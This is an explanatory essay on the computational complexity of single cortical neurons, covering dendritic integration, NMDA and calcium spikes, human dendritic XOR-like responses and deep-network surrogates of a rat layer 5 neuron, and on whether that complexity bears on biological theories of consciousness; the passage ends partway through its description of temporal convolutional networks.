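# The computational complexity of single neurons, and whether it makes consciousness depend on biology

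## What does an artificial neuron leave out of a real one?

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and sends out its own signal when enough of them arrive close together. An artificial neuron is a short mathematical formula that does something loosely similar with numbers. Modern AI systems connect very large numbers of these formulas into neural networks. In 2021, David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem tried to measure the difference between real and artificial neurons. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?*, they needed an artificial network five to eight layers deep to copy one simulated rat neuron. One interpretation of such results is that consciousness depends on living tissue in a way that no computer could match. A rival interpretation is that artificial units are simply cruder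 than real neurons, and that more units or better ones would close the gap.

### From synapse to spike

The cortex, the folded sheet of tissue on the outside of the brain, has more than 10,000 neuron cell bodies and several kilometres of connecting fibre in each cubic millimetre (Gerstner, Kistler and colleagues, *Neuronal Dynamics*). Its main excitatory cell, one that makes its targets more likely to fire, is the pyramidal neuron. *Anatomy and physiology of the thick-tufted layer 5 pyramidal neuron* (Ramaswamy and Markram, 2015) describes one of the best-studied kinds, which sits deep in the cortex. This neuron has a roughly triangular cell body, or soma, and branches called basal dendrites spread out from the base. A single long apical dendrite climbs from the top towards the brain's surface, gives off side branches and ends in a bushy tuft just under the surface. One output fibre, the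 axon, leaves the cell and divides many times.

A neuron receives signals at synapses, the junctions where other neurons' axons meet it. At chemical synapses, the common kind, a narrow gap separates the axon from the receiving cell's membrane. When a signal arrives, the axon releases neurotransmitter molecules into the gap. Receptors on the receiving membrane detect them, channels in the membrane open, and ions flow in, changing the voltage across it. A typical pyramidal neuron in the upper layers of a rodent's cortex has about 10,000 excitatory synapses. The review *Synaptic transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex* gives an estimate of 20,000 to 30,000 for the human equivalent, based on computer modelling rather than a direct count.

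At rest, the voltage inside the cell is about 65 millivolts lower than outside. One excitatory input raises the voltage (depolarises the membrane) by about 1 millivolt, and inhibitory inputs usually lower it. The cell fires at a threshold 20 to 30 millivolts above rest, so Gerstner and colleagues estimate that 20 to 50 inputs have to arrive within a short window. When they do, the voltage rises by about 100 millivolts and falls back within a millisecond or two. This spike, or action potential, travels down the axon without changing shape and reaches the synapses on other cells, often more than 10,000 of them. Because all the spikes of one neuron look alike, they carry information only through their number and timing.

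A neuron's input-output function is the mapping from the spikes it receives to the spikes it sends. So far, this account has described dendrites as only collecting voltage and passing it along, and the artificial neuron is based on the same description.

### The artificial unit

The standard artificial neuron is

y = f(w·x + b)

Here x is a list of input numbers and w is a list of weights, one for each input. The expression w·x is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its weight. The bias b shifts this sum up or down, and the activation function f is a fixed rule that turns the result into the output y.

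An artificial neuron might receive three inputs, x = (1, 0.5, 2), with weights w = (0.8, −0.6, 0.3) and bias b = −0.5. The weighted sum is 0.8 − 0.3 + 0.6 = 1.1, and adding the bias gives 0.6. A common choice of f leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the output is 0.6. The second input has a negative weight, so it acts like inhibition. Raising it from 0.5 to 3 lowers the total to −0.9 and the output to 0.

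This formula descends from the model neuron in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (McCulloch and Pitts, 1943). McCulloch and Pitts wanted to describe nervous activity in the language of logic, and they made the neuron as simple as that purpose allowed. Their model neuron either fires or stays silent. It fires when a fixed number of excitatory synapses, its threshold, are active together, wherever they lie on the cell, but a single active inhibitory synapse prevents it from firing. With two excitatory inputs, a threshold of one gives the logical operation OR and a threshold of two gives AND. Synapses in the model run only from an axon to a soma, so the neuron has no dendrites. It also has no adjustable weights.

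McCulloch and Pitts knew that they were making some of these assumptions for convenience, and they proved that several of them made no difference to what a network could do. For instance, if inhibition in a real cell only raises the threshold instead of vetoing the spike, some other network of veto-style units still gives the same results, though perhaps not at the same time. This is an early example of how extra wiring can sometimes replace detail that a modeller leaves out of the unit, which is important when comparing brains and machines.

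Rosenblatt (1958), in *The Perceptron*, moved closer to the modern form. The perceptron is a hypothetical nervous system that can learn to sort visual patterns. A unit fires if the sum of its excitatory and inhibitory impulses reaches a threshold, so inhibition now subtracts from excitation. The system learns by letting active units gain "value", which makes their later impulses count for more, whereas a modern network adjusts every weight separately. Rosenblatt harshly criticized earlier logical models of the brain and thought that refining them would not explain biological intelligence. But the criticism was mostly that their wiring was too exact and orderly, and the perceptron's units were about as simple as theirs.

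Neuroscientists call any model of this sort a point neuron, which has no spatial structure, sums its weighted inputs and applies one output rule. If you shuffle the inputs in the example above, moving each weight along with its input, the answer stays the same, because nothing in the formula represents where an input arrives. On a real neuron, position matters. Stingl, Draguhn and Both (2024), in *A dendrite is a dendrite is a dendrite?*, point out that inhibition on one branch can cancel an excitatory input there while barely affecting an input on another branch. Two inputs to the same stretch of dendrite can also set off a large local response that neither would produce alone. The formula can't represent this local response because its only nonlinear step comes after all the inputs have been summed.

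### Putting time and space back

The formula also has no clock. The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron supplies one, and it is a natural next step towards realism, although historically it came first. The French physiologist Louis Lapicque described an early version in 1907, according to the review *Modeling the volume of tissue activated in deep brain stimulation*. The model treats the cell membrane as a simple electrical circuit that stores charge and slowly leaks it:

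τ du/dt = −(u − u_rest) + R·I

Here u is the voltage, u_rest is its resting value, I is the incoming current and R is the resistance of the membrane. The first term on the right pulls the voltage back towards rest, and the second pushes it away. The time constant τ sets the speed of the leak. EPFL's *Integrate-And-Fire Models*, from the online edition of the Gerstner textbook, gives a value of around 10 milliseconds for a typical neuron, so about 37% of a disturbance is left after 10 milliseconds. When u reaches the threshold, the model records a spike at that instant and resets the voltage to a lower value.

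Suppose each input adds 1 millivolt and the threshold is 25 millivolts above rest. Thirty inputs arriving at once will fire the cell. If the same thirty arrive evenly over 100 milliseconds, the voltage never rises more than about 3.5 millivolts above rest, because most of each contribution leaks away before enough others arrive. An artificial unit that only counted the inputs would give the same output in both cases. But the integrate-and-fire model is also a point neuron, because it has a single voltage for the whole cell.

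Modelling a neuron as more than a point took two further pieces of work. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley studied the giant axon of the squid and wrote equations for the ion channels that produce the spike. These equations let a model generate the spike itself, whereas the integrate-and-fire neuron only marks its time. Then, in the 1960s, Wilfrid Rall modelled the dendritic tree as a set of connected electrical cables. His approach settled a dispute about why recordings from the cell bodies of motor neurons showed synaptic signals of many different shapes. The usual explanation was that some synapses worked faster than others. *An efficient analytical reduction of detailed nonlinear neuron models* recounts how Rall's simulations showed that the synapses' differing distances from the cell body were enough to explain the variety. A signal that starts far out on a dendrite arrives at the cell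 body smaller and more drawn out than one that starts nearby.

A biophysical model combines the two. The modeller cuts the neuron into short sections, or compartments, each small enough to have roughly one voltage, and writes an equation for every one of them:

C_j dV_j/dt = (synaptic current) − (ion-channel current) + Σ_k g_jk (V_k − V_j)

The voltage V_j of compartment j changes with the current entering through its synapses, the current leaving through its own channels, and the current flowing in from each neighbouring compartment k. C_j is the compartment's capacity to store charge, and g_jk measures how easily current passes between compartments j and k. A computer solves the equations for all the compartments together in very small time steps. A large dendritic tree can need more than 1,000 compartments, according to the review *Neuromorphic algorithms for brain implants*.

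In *Models of Neocortical Layer 5b Pyramidal Cells* (2011), Hay, Hill and colleagues built the model cell that Beniaguev, Segev and London later set out to copy. They used recordings from the somas and dendrites of adult rat neurons to work out how densely each type of ion channel should cover each part of the cell. The model has ten kinds of ionic current: two of sodium, five of potassium, two of calcium and one that carries a mix of ions. Its calcium channels are spread so unevenly that no single number in w could represent them. *Simulations predict differing phase responses to excitation vs. inhibition* describes a "hot zone" on the model's apical dendrite, roughly 685 to 885 micrometres from the soma, where one type of calcium channel is 100 times as dense as elsewhere and the other is 10 times as dense.

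This neuron model also leaves things out. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, drawing on the philosopher Rosa Cao, mentions nitric oxide that diffuses straight through cell membranes, chemicals delivered by the blood, and the influence of glia, the brain's supporting cells. None of these is among the ten currents. Nobody can yet record the full input-output function of a living neuron, so the model can't be fully checked against one.

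### Layers, depth and training

Units become useful when the outputs of some are inputs to others. In the simplest arrangement, units form layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. The number of layers is the network's depth. The network's parameters are its weights and biases. A layer of 100 units with 100 inputs each has 10,000 weights and 100 biases.

A computer finds these numbers by training the network. It starts from random values, runs the network on examples with known answers, measures the error, and adjusts each number slightly to reduce it. It repeats this many times. The examples can be labeled pictures. They can also be the input spikes of a biophysical model paired with its output spikes, in which case the network learns to imitate a neuron.

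Depth can indicate how hard a task is because some tasks that are impossible for a single unit are easy for two layers. For example, a unit that fires when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero cannot be set to fire only when exactly one of its two inputs is on. It must stay silent when both are off, so b cannot be positive. It must fire when either input is on alone, so w₁ + b and w₂ + b must both be above zero. Their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2b, is then above zero, and because b is not positive, w₁ + w₂ + b is above zero too. The unit therefore also fires when both inputs are on. In a two-layer network, one unit can compute OR, another can compute AND, and a third can fire when the OR unit is on and the AND unit is off.

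### Three positions on consciousness

Consciousness here means experience, such as the sting of a pinch, the look of a page, or a tune running through the head. It is different from being intelligent or being awake. Schwitzgebel uses the familiar philosophical phrase that there is "something it's like" to be a conscious creature.

Computational functionalism is the view that carrying out the right computations is sufficient for consciousness, whatever carries them out. Alan Turing expressed a similar attitude in 1952 when he said it was of no interest that the brain has "the consistency of cold porridge", although the passage as Quanta Magazine presents it is about computing ability. A functionalist can still think that no existing AI system is conscious, because none performs the right computations, and that the right computations include much of what happens inside dendrites.

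Substrate dependence is the claim that consciousness requires a particular kind of physical material or mechanism, not only the right organisation. Biological naturalism is the more specific claim that consciousness depends on biological properties that ordinary computers lack. Its sympathisers disagree about which properties those are. The neuroscientist Anil Seth emphasises how living things maintain themselves, while the philosopher Ned Block focuses on the physical processes that carry out the brain's computations.

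Philosophers have mostly discussed the strong thesis that every experience is identical with some biological state. *In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness* (Saad, 2024) proposes a weaker claim that would also rule out conscious machines. This "biological requirement" holds that, at least under our world's laws of nature, having experiences requires having biological states. Someone could accept the requirement while rejecting the identity thesis. They could also hold a hybrid view, on which consciousness needs both a certain functional organisation and biology as part of its physical basis. On that view, a non-biological machine with the right organisation would still not be conscious.

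Arguments that start from the complexity of neurons tend to conflate three claims that need different evidence. The first is that real neurons are more complex than the formula that defines an artificial unit. Physiology supports this well enough that a functionalist and a biological naturalist can both accept it. The second is an engineering claim, that neurons are hard to copy. How hard depends on how exact the copy has to be and what it is built from. The third is substrate dependence, the claim that consciousness needs the material neurons are made of, and neither of the first two claims entails it. A neuron could be very hard to copy even if its role in consciousness didn't depend on its material. It could also turn out to be easy to make a copy that matched the neuron spike for spike but lacked some property of living cells on which experience depends.

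## How does a dendrite compute?

A dendrite is a thin tube of membrane filled with salty fluid, and electrically it behaves much like a leaky cable. This cable-like behavior is enough to change the signals that travel along the dendrite. Receptors and ion channels in the membrane can also make several inputs together produce far more voltage than the sum of what each would produce alone, and occasionally less.

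### Filtering along a passive cable

When a synapse opens, current enters the dendrite at that point. Some of it flows along the inside of the branch and some leaks out through the membrane on the way. For a steady current in a long, uniform cable, the voltage change shrinks exponentially with distance:

V(x) = V(0)·exp(−x/λ), where λ = √(d·R_m / 4R_i)

V(0) is the voltage change at the synapse and x is the distance from it. The length constant λ is the distance over which the change falls to about 37% of its starting size. It depends on the branch's diameter d, the membrane's resistance R_m and the resistance R_i of the fluid inside the branch, so thick branches with little leak carry signals furthest.

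Real dendrites taper and branch, so physiologists measure the length constant, λ, directly. Gidon, Zolnik and colleagues (2020), in *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*, recorded simultaneously from the soma and apical dendrite of individual cells in slices of human cortex. Layers 2 and 3 are in the upper part of the cortex, and the cell bodies were on average about 850 micrometres below the surface. For steady signals travelling from dendrite to soma, λ was 195 micrometres. At that rate, a signal falls to about 13% of its original size over an extra 400 micrometres.

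In the other direction, from soma to dendrite, λ was 475 micrometres. The difference is due to electrical load. The soma and its many branches draw off a lot of current, so the voltage drops steeply as a signal approaches them, while the thin closed tips of the dendritic tree draw very little. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (2025) expresses the load on the soma as the conductance of the dendrites divided by that of the isolated soma. For one human neuron from the upper layers, the ratio was about 40.

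Distant inputs also arrive later, because the current has to charge the membrane along the way. The same review gives an average speed of 0.9 metres per second for synaptic signals in human apical dendrites, so a signal takes about a millisecond to travel 850 micrometres.

A synapse opens a conductance, so the current through it depends on the membrane voltage already present. If synapses injected fixed currents instead, the neuron would do little more than a point neuron that delays and filters each input separately before adding them up. The current through an excitatory synapse shrinks as the membrane approaches 0 millivolts, where it stops. Two neighbouring inputs on a passive dendrite therefore produce slightly less than the sum of their separate effects. NMDA receptors reverse this, so that neighbouring inputs can produce more than that sum.

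### The magnesium block

Most excitatory synapses in the cortex release glutamate, which acts on two main kinds of receptor. AMPA receptors open when glutamate binds and close again quickly. NMDA receptors also bind glutamate, but at rest a magnesium ion blocks the pore. *Can NMDA Spikes Dictate Computations of Local Networks and Behavior?* describes how the fast depolarisation from AMPA receptors can release the magnesium, after which sodium and calcium flow in for tens to hundreds of milliseconds. An NMDA receptor therefore passes a large current only if glutamate has arrived and the membrane around it is already depolarised.

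Modellers commonly write the fraction of the conductance that is available at voltage V as

B(V) = 1 / (1 + ([Mg]/3.57)·exp(−γV))

where [Mg] is the magnesium concentration outside the cell in millimolar and γ sets how steeply the block depends on voltage. With γ = 0.062 per millivolt and 1 millimolar magnesium, about 4% of the conductance is available at −70 millivolts and 51% at −20. Gidon and colleagues used a steeper value, 0.077, in their model of a human cell. The same calculation then gives less than 2% at −70 and 43% at −20.

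A small calculation shows how this affects neighbouring inputs. It models a short stretch of dendrite that rests at −70 millivolts and has several identical NMDA inputs. Each input, if fully unblocked, would have 1.29 times the conductance of the membrane leak. The voltage settles where the current entering through the receptors equals the current leaking out. The calculation uses γ = 0.062 and ignores AMPA receptors, timing and the spread of current along the branch. For comparison, the middle column keeps the block at its level when only one input is active.

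| Inputs active together | Rise with a fixed block (mV) | Rise with a voltage-dependent block (mV) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 9 | 15 |
| 3 | 13 | 42 |
| 4 | 16 | 51 |

With the real block, the second input adds 10 millivolts and the third adds 27, because each arrives at a membrane that the others have already depolarised. The fourth adds only 9, because the voltage is nearing the level where the current stops. The response therefore follows an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, as the number of inputs increases. With a fixed block, each further input would add a little less than the one before. If the same three inputs were on separate branches, each would produce 5 millivolts without increasing the effect of the others.

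### NMDA, sodium and calcium spikes

When enough neighbouring inputs are active, depolarisation removes magnesium from the NMDA receptors, which lets in more current and depolarises the membrane further. This feedback produces an NMDA spike. *Synaptic integration and NMDA spikes in a layer 5 pyramidal neuron model* (Farinella, Gleeson and colleagues, 2011) describes it as a local rise of about 40 to 50 millivolts that lasts 50 to 100 milliseconds, many times longer than a spike in the axon. Because the receptors need glutamate, the spike stays in the stretch of dendrite where the active synapses are, although some of its voltage spreads passively to the soma. *Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons*, a 2018 modelling paper by Eyal and colleagues, estimates that about 20 clustered synapses are enough to start an NMDA spike in a human cell.

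Other dendritic spikes do not need local glutamate. Voltage-gated sodium channels, the kind that drive the spike in the axon, are also found in many dendrites, where they can produce a brief local spike. They also help spikes from the soma travel back into the dendritic tree. In the human neurons that Gidon and colleagues studied, these returning spikes faded with a length constant of 290 micrometres, so a single spike was weak by the time it reached the upper part of the apical dendrite.

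Calcium spikes are slower and larger. In the thick layer 5 pyramidal neuron, they start far up the apical dendrite, where the model of Hay and colleagues has a dense band of calcium channels. A 1999 experiment on rat neurons used two electrodes on the apical dendrite and one on the soma to show how these spikes link input high on the dendrite to firing at the soma. A small input high on the dendrite, shaped like a synaptic signal, had almost no effect at the soma. A single spike started at the soma travelled up the dendrite but did not set off a calcium spike there. When the input and the spike came close together in time, the dendrite fired a calcium spike, whose current reached the soma and could make the cell fire a burst of spikes instead of one.

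This mechanism makes the cell sensitive to inputs that arrive near the soma and near the cortical surface at the same time. The two sets of inputs often come from different parts of the brain. Some neuroscientists connect the mechanism with awareness. A point neuron has no equivalent because it has no second place where a spike could start.

### Where and when the inputs arrive

If neighbouring inputs boost one another, two inputs to the same branch should add up differently from two inputs to different branches. In 2004 a team from Haifa and Los Angeles tested this in slices of rat cortex. They filled layer 5 pyramidal neurons with a dye that made the thin dendrites visible, and placed two stimulating electrodes beside chosen spots on them, usually 80 to 250 micrometres from the soma. Each electrode gave two pulses 20 milliseconds apart. The team activated each spot alone and then both together,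 and compared the soma's response to both with the sum of its responses to each.

Weak inputs to two spots 20 to 40 micrometres apart on one branch simply added up. Once the combined response at the soma exceeded about 3.3 millivolts, it jumped to roughly 2.6 times the sum on average. For very strong inputs it fell slightly below the sum, mostly because input to one spot alone could start a local spike. Inputs to different branches added up almost exactly over a wide range of strengths, so the S-shaped curve from the calculation above applied only within a single branch.

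Drugs that block NMDA receptors removed the boost in seven of ten neurons and reduced it by about 80% in the other three, where sodium channels may have produced the remainder. Because the NMDA current is slow, the two inputs could be up to 40 milliseconds apart and still boost each other. The experiment studied responses too small to make the cell fire, in slices where most of the brain's normal background activity was missing. It therefore shows how inputs can combine, but not how often they combine this way in a living brain.

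Experiments on the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, found a similar dependence on spacing. The review *Two-Photon Uncaging of Glutamate* reports that inputs to the main apical dendrite of pyramidal neurons there boosted one another when they arrived together within a 20-micrometre stretch, but the same number spread over more than 100 micrometres did not. In two-photon uncaging, the experimenter bathes the tissue in an inactive form of glutamate and uses a focused laser to activate it at single synapses, which is far more precise than using an electrode.

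Branco, Clark and Häusser (2010), in *Dendritic discrimination of temporal input sequences in cortical neurons*, used laser uncaging to test whether the order of inputs matters. They activated synapses along a dendrite one after another, either from the tip inwards or from the soma outwards. According to *History-Dependent Excitability as a Single-Cell Substrate of Transient Memory for Information Discrimination*, inward sequences consistently depolarised the soma more than outward ones.

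Cable delays explain part of this. Suppose signals from three synapses take 2, 4 and 6 milliseconds to peak at the soma, and the experimenter activates the synapses 2 milliseconds apart. If the farthest goes first, all three signals peak together, 6 milliseconds after the start. If the nearest goes first, they peak at 2, 6 and 10 milliseconds and overlap much less. The rest of the mechanism that Branco and colleagues identified combines NMDA receptors with a gradient of impedance along the dendrite. A given current changes the voltage more near the thin tip than close to the soma, so the order of activation affects how much of the receptors' magnesium block the inputs lift.

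So the cell can tell apart two patterns that contain the same inputs in different orders, and Branco and colleagues found that it can also do this when the inputs are scattered across the whole dendritic tree. But *Dendritic heterosynaptic plasticity arises from calcium-based input learning* points out that a passive dendrite always favours the inward order, and that a neuron would have to change its synapses through learning to favour outward sequences as well.

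### The neuron as a two-layer network

If each thin branch applies its own S-shaped rule and the soma then adds up the results, the neuron has the structure of a small network:

y = g( Σ_j a_j · s( Σ_i w_ij x_ij ) )

The inner sum adds the weighted inputs x_ij on branch j, and s is the sigmoid for that branch. The outer sum combines the branches, where a_j is how strongly branch j affects the soma, and g turns the total into a firing rate. In artificial-network terms, the branches are a hidden layer and the soma is the output unit. If s were linear, the two sums would merge and the formula would reduce to the point neuron.

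Poirazi, Brannon and Mel (2003), in *Pyramidal neuron as two-layer neural network*, tested this formula on a detailed compartmental model of a hippocampal pyramidal neuron. They activated dozens of synapses at high frequency, in different arrangements across the apical dendrites, and recorded how fast the model cell fired. The formula predicted the firing rate, using one sigmoid unit for each of the several dozen long, thin terminal branches. The laboratory result on same-branch and different-branch inputs came a year later and matched the model's prediction, which supports the formula.

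The formula is still a coarse summary. It treats a whole branch as one unit, but the 2004 experiment found that inputs far apart on the same branch don't boost one another, so a long branch may contain several units. It also leaves out the order of inputs and the calcium spike, and it predicts an average firing rate, which is much easier to predict than the exact times of individual spikes. Xiao, Yadav and Jayant (2024), in *Probing multiplexed basal dendritic computations using two-photon 3D holographic uncaging*, activated synapses on several basal branches of layer 5 cells at once and concluded that dendritic nonlinearities also shape the pattern of spikes at the soma. Beniaguev, Segev and London needed a network with more than two layers to copy a neuron's spikes at millisecond resolution, although a far shallower network sufficed once they removed the neuron's NMDA receptors.

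### XOR in a human dendrite

If all inputs to the two-layer neuron are excitatory and every sigmoid only rises, adding an input can never lower the output. The neuron therefore cannot compute exclusive or (XOR), which requires firing for either of two inputs alone but not for both together.

A single threshold unit cannot compute XOR, even with negative weights, because a unit that stays silent when both inputs are off and fires for each input alone must also fire for both together. On a graph, the four input combinations are the corners of a square, and a threshold unit divides the square with one line. The two corners where XOR needs a spike are diagonally opposite, so no line can separate them from the other two. A task is called linearly separable if one line can solve it (or one flat surface, when there are more inputs), so XOR is not linearly separable.

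This limit applies only if a unit keeps firing however far its total rises above the threshold. A unit whose output rises and then falls as the total increases can compute XOR in a single step. With both weights equal to 1, the possible totals are 0, 1 and 2, and the unit computes XOR if it responds at 1 but not at 0 or 2.

Gidon and colleagues found a dendritic spike with this kind of response in tissue that surgeons had removed from outside the diseased area during operations on 27 patients with epilepsy and three with brain tumours. The team sealed glass electrodes onto the soma and apical dendrite of layer 2/3 pyramidal neurons and injected current into the dendrite. Fişek and Häusser (2020), in *Are Human Dendrites Different?*, count these among the first such recordings from human cortical dendrites.

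Many of the dendrites fired spikes that were about 44 millivolts high and 4.4 milliseconds wide. Cadmium, which blocks calcium channels, stopped the spikes, but a drug that blocks sodium channels did not. Gidon and colleagues named the spikes dendritic calcium action potentials, or dCaAPs, and reported that nobody had described them in the cortex of another mammal.

dCaAPs were unusual in that they were tallest when the current just reached the threshold and shrank as the current increased. An axonal spike has the same height however far the current exceeds the threshold. Measurements from 12 dendrites fitted an exponential decline in dCaAP height, with a constant of 0.39 times the threshold current. On that curve, a current 39% above threshold leaves about 37% of the height, and twice the threshold current leaves about 8%.

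It is less clear how much this affects the cell's output. In 17 of 37 cells, each dCaAP triggered one spike at the soma. In the other 20, the dCaAPs stayed in the dendrite, and the 12 dendrites used for the decline curve came from this group. The most direct evidence of an effect on output is that a stronger current into the dendrite made the soma fire less in four of the 12 cells with repeated dCaAPs that reached the soma. One cell fired when its dendrite received 260 or 275 picoamperes, but not when it received more or less.

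Gidon and colleagues simulated a human neuron computing XOR, but nobody recorded a real one doing it. In the simulation, two groups of 25 excitatory synapses contacted the same part of the apical dendrite. Either group alone triggered full dCaAPs, and both together triggered small ones. The modellers had programmed the simulated spike to shrink as input grew stronger, so the simulation shows what would follow from that shrinkage but isn't independent evidence that it happens. In a separate model, they did reproduce the shrinkage from known types of calcium and potassium channel.

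In another version of the simulation, the dCaAPs were closer to the soma and the first group had 35 synapses. That group alone made the soma fire 1.7 times a second. Adding the second group reduced the rate to 0.54, but XOR requires the soma to stay silent when both groups are active. Inhibitory synapses far out on the dendrite then raised the rate to 1.5, because they brought the voltage back towards the level at which dCaAPs are tallest.

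A later experiment with real synapses found no XOR-like drop. In *Geometrical determinant of nonlinear synaptic integration in human cortical pyramidal neurons*, Yoon (2024) released glutamate at synapses on the apical tufts of human layer 2/3 neurons while recording from the soma. The result doesn't rule out dCaAPs, because Yoon stimulated a different part of the dendrite and recorded only at the soma, and more than half of the dCaAPs in the earlier study never caused the soma to fire. But the evidence for XOR still consists of injected current and simulation. The October 2026 review *Local processors* nevertheless states that the human dendritic spike can implement XOR within a single branch, without mentioning that this hasn't been shown with synaptic input.

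Even a confirmed XOR would show only that one neuron can compute something that one standard threshold unit cannot. Three standard units in two layers can also compute XOR, and so can one artificial unit whose response rises and then falls as its input increases. *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity* (von Hünerbein, Benitez and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about comparing neurons to deep networks. It treats active dendritic computation as beyond dispute, but argues that showing a neuron to be equivalent to a network of simple units does not explain why a brain would need dendrites to do the same job. It proposes that separate compartments give each synapse the local signals it needs for learning.

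### How readily do human dendrites produce NMDA spikes?

Physiologists have learned most of what they know about NMDA spikes from rats and mice, and they disagree about how much of it applies to humans. Testa-Silva, Rosier and colleagues (2022), in *High synaptic threshold for dendritic NMDA spike generation in human layer 2/3*, looked for these spikes in tissue from neurosurgery patients. They used a pipette to apply increasing doses of glutamate to thin dendrites about 150 micrometres from the soma. They counted a cell as producing an NMDA spike if its response rose steeply along a sigmoid and reached a high voltage, unlike the responses they recorded after blocking NMDA receptors. Three of nine human cells met this criterion. When the team electrically stimulated nearby axons, two of eight human cells met it, compared with 11 of 15 mouse cells.

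Testa-Silva and colleagues attribute the difference to dendrite thickness. At the relevant distance, basal dendrites averaged 1.34 micrometres across in their human model cell and 0.72 in the mouse one. A thicker branch has more membrane and a wider core, so the same synaptic current spreads out more and changes the local voltage less, which leaves more of the magnesium block in place. In a simplified model with one dendrite, widening the dendrite from 0.75 to 1.25 micrometres roughly doubled the synaptic conductance needed for an NMDA spike. Changing the dendrite's length, resting voltage or membrane properties, or the steepness γ of the block, had much smaller effects.

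Yoon studied a larger sample, 172 cells from 22 patients, and reached a different conclusion. Yoon used a laser to activate up to 35 chosen synapses on one stretch of dendrite, then compared the response at the soma with the sum of the responses to each synapse alone. Once enough synapses were active, the response exceeded this sum in basal, side and tuft dendrites, and calcium entered the dendrite at the same threshold. These results suggest that all human layer 2/3 dendrites can boost clustered inputs.

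The two results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Testa-Silva and colleagues looked for a large, steep event at the soma, whereas Yoon counted any response that exceeded the sum of the responses to individual inputs and came with a calcium signal. A modest boost could therefore meet Yoon's criterion but not Testa-Silva's. An electrode or a glutamate pipette also gives little control over how many synapses on a branch become active, so some human cells may not have received enough clustered input. That would be consistent with human dendrites having a higher threshold for NMDA spikes, but not with their being unable to produce them, which neither study claims.

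Whether the threshold is higher depends partly on how strong human synapses are. The 2018 paper *Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons* concluded that human and rodent cells need similar numbers of synapses for an NMDA spike, because stronger synapses and favourable membrane properties compensate for human cells' larger size. The simulations by Testa-Silva and colleagues used a peak NMDA conductance of 500 picosiemens per synapse. Gidon and colleagues, who based their synapses partly on the 2018 paper, used 1,300. A model branch with synapses 2.6 times as strong needs far fewer of them to reach the same total conductance. This could explain much of the disagreement between the models, but not why mouse cells in the laboratory produced clear NMDA spikes so much more often than human cells did.

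Findings on other dendritic spikes are mixed too. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* contrasts the short calcium spikes reported by Gidon and colleagues with a 2022 study by Gooch and colleagues, which found that human and rodent apical dendrites combine strong inputs in similar ways. *Spatial characterization of backpropagating action potential-evoked Ca2+ signals in human cortical layer 2/3 pyramidal neurons* (Szöts, 2026) reports that at least four types of calcium channel contribute to the calcium signals that returning spikes cause in human dendrites, and that the channels' contributions vary along the branch.

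All these human samples come from patients, and the condition that led to surgery may affect the results. In Yoon's data, neurons from people with epilepsy needed more depolarisation to start boosting their inputs than neurons from people with tumours, even though doctors had judged both kinds of tissue to be healthy. Many people with epilepsy take drugs that act on the properties these experiments measure, and tumours can alter nearby synapses. Testa-Silva and colleagues could not rule out effects from medication, tissue quality or the patients being older than the mice.

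## How deep a network does it take to copy one cortical neuron?

The two-layer formula of Poirazi, Brannon and Mel predicts how often a neuron fires. Beniaguev, Segev and London wanted an artificial network that would also predict the timing of each spike to the millisecond. They published the result in the journal *Neuron* as *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), which is also the first chapter of Beniaguev's doctoral thesis, *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (2023).

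They trained a surrogate network, an artificial network that learns to give the same outputs as a biophysical model when it receives the same inputs. The surrogate contains no equations for membranes or ion channels. If a small network can learn to predict the cell's spikes, the cell's input-output function is simple in at least one sense, but if only large, deep networks can do so, the function is probably complicated.

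### The cell and its input

They copied the rat layer 5 model that Hay and colleagues built in 2011. Hay and colleagues set its 22 free parameters, mostly channel densities, with an evolutionary algorithm, which generates many candidate models, keeps those that best match the recordings and varies them again. They tuned the model to reproduce both the train of spikes that the soma fires during a steady current and the burst that follows a calcium spike in the apical dendrite. Candidates tuned to only one of these behaviours could fail badly at the other. Both behaviours are responses to current injected through an electrode, so the model's response to thousands of scattered synapses is an extrapolation from those recordings.

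Beniaguev, Segev and London added one excitatory and one inhibitory synapse to each of the model's 639 compartments, for a total of 1,278 input channels. The excitatory synapses had both AMPA and NMDA receptors, each with a peak conductance of 400 picosiemens. The AMPA current decayed within a few milliseconds, whereas the NMDA current had a decay time of 70 milliseconds.

Each synapse received spikes at random moments, at a rate that varied over time and was proportional to the length of its compartment. At its strongest, the input was equivalent to 8,000 excitatory synapses active once a second and 2,000 inhibitory ones active four times a second. The cell fired about once per second on average. The team simulated more than 200 hours of this activity and divided it into 1-millisecond bins, each too short to hold more than one spike. Two hundred hours contain 720 million bins, of which about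 720,000 hold an output spike.

### How a temporal convolutional network works

Whether a neuron fires now depends on what it received over the past tens of milliseconds, so the surrogate needs access to the recent past. The team used a temporal convolutional network, or TCN, a design that Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2018), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Generic Convolutional and Recurrent Networks for Sequence Modeling*, describe and test. A unit in its first layer computes

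h_c[t] = f( b_c + Σ_s Σ_τ w_c[s, τ] · x[s, t − τ] )

The input x[s, t − τ] is 1 if synapse s received a spike τ milliseconds before time t, and 0 otherwise. The delay τ runs from 0 to k − 1, where k is the length of the filter, and w_c is a grid of weights with one entry for each synapse and delay. This is the same weighted sum as in the standard artificial neuron, except that every input has a separate weight for each moment in the recent past. The same grid applies at every time t. Because τ is never negative, the prediction for time t doesn't use any later spikes.

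Each grid of weights produces one stream of numbers, called a channel. The next layer treats the channels below it as its inputs and applies filters of its own, so a unit high in the network depends on a longer stretch of the past than a unit low down. With filters of lengths k₁, k₂ and so on, the total window is

T = 1 + Σ_l (k_l − 1)

Three layers with 10-millisecond filters, for example, cover 28 milliseconds. Bai and colleagues also describe filters that skip time steps, with wider gaps in higher layers, so the window can grow exponentially with depth. The main alternative is a recurrent network, which carries a running summary of the past from one step to the next. A TCN has no such summary and must keep the raw input for the whole window, but it can process all the time steps of a long recording in parallel.

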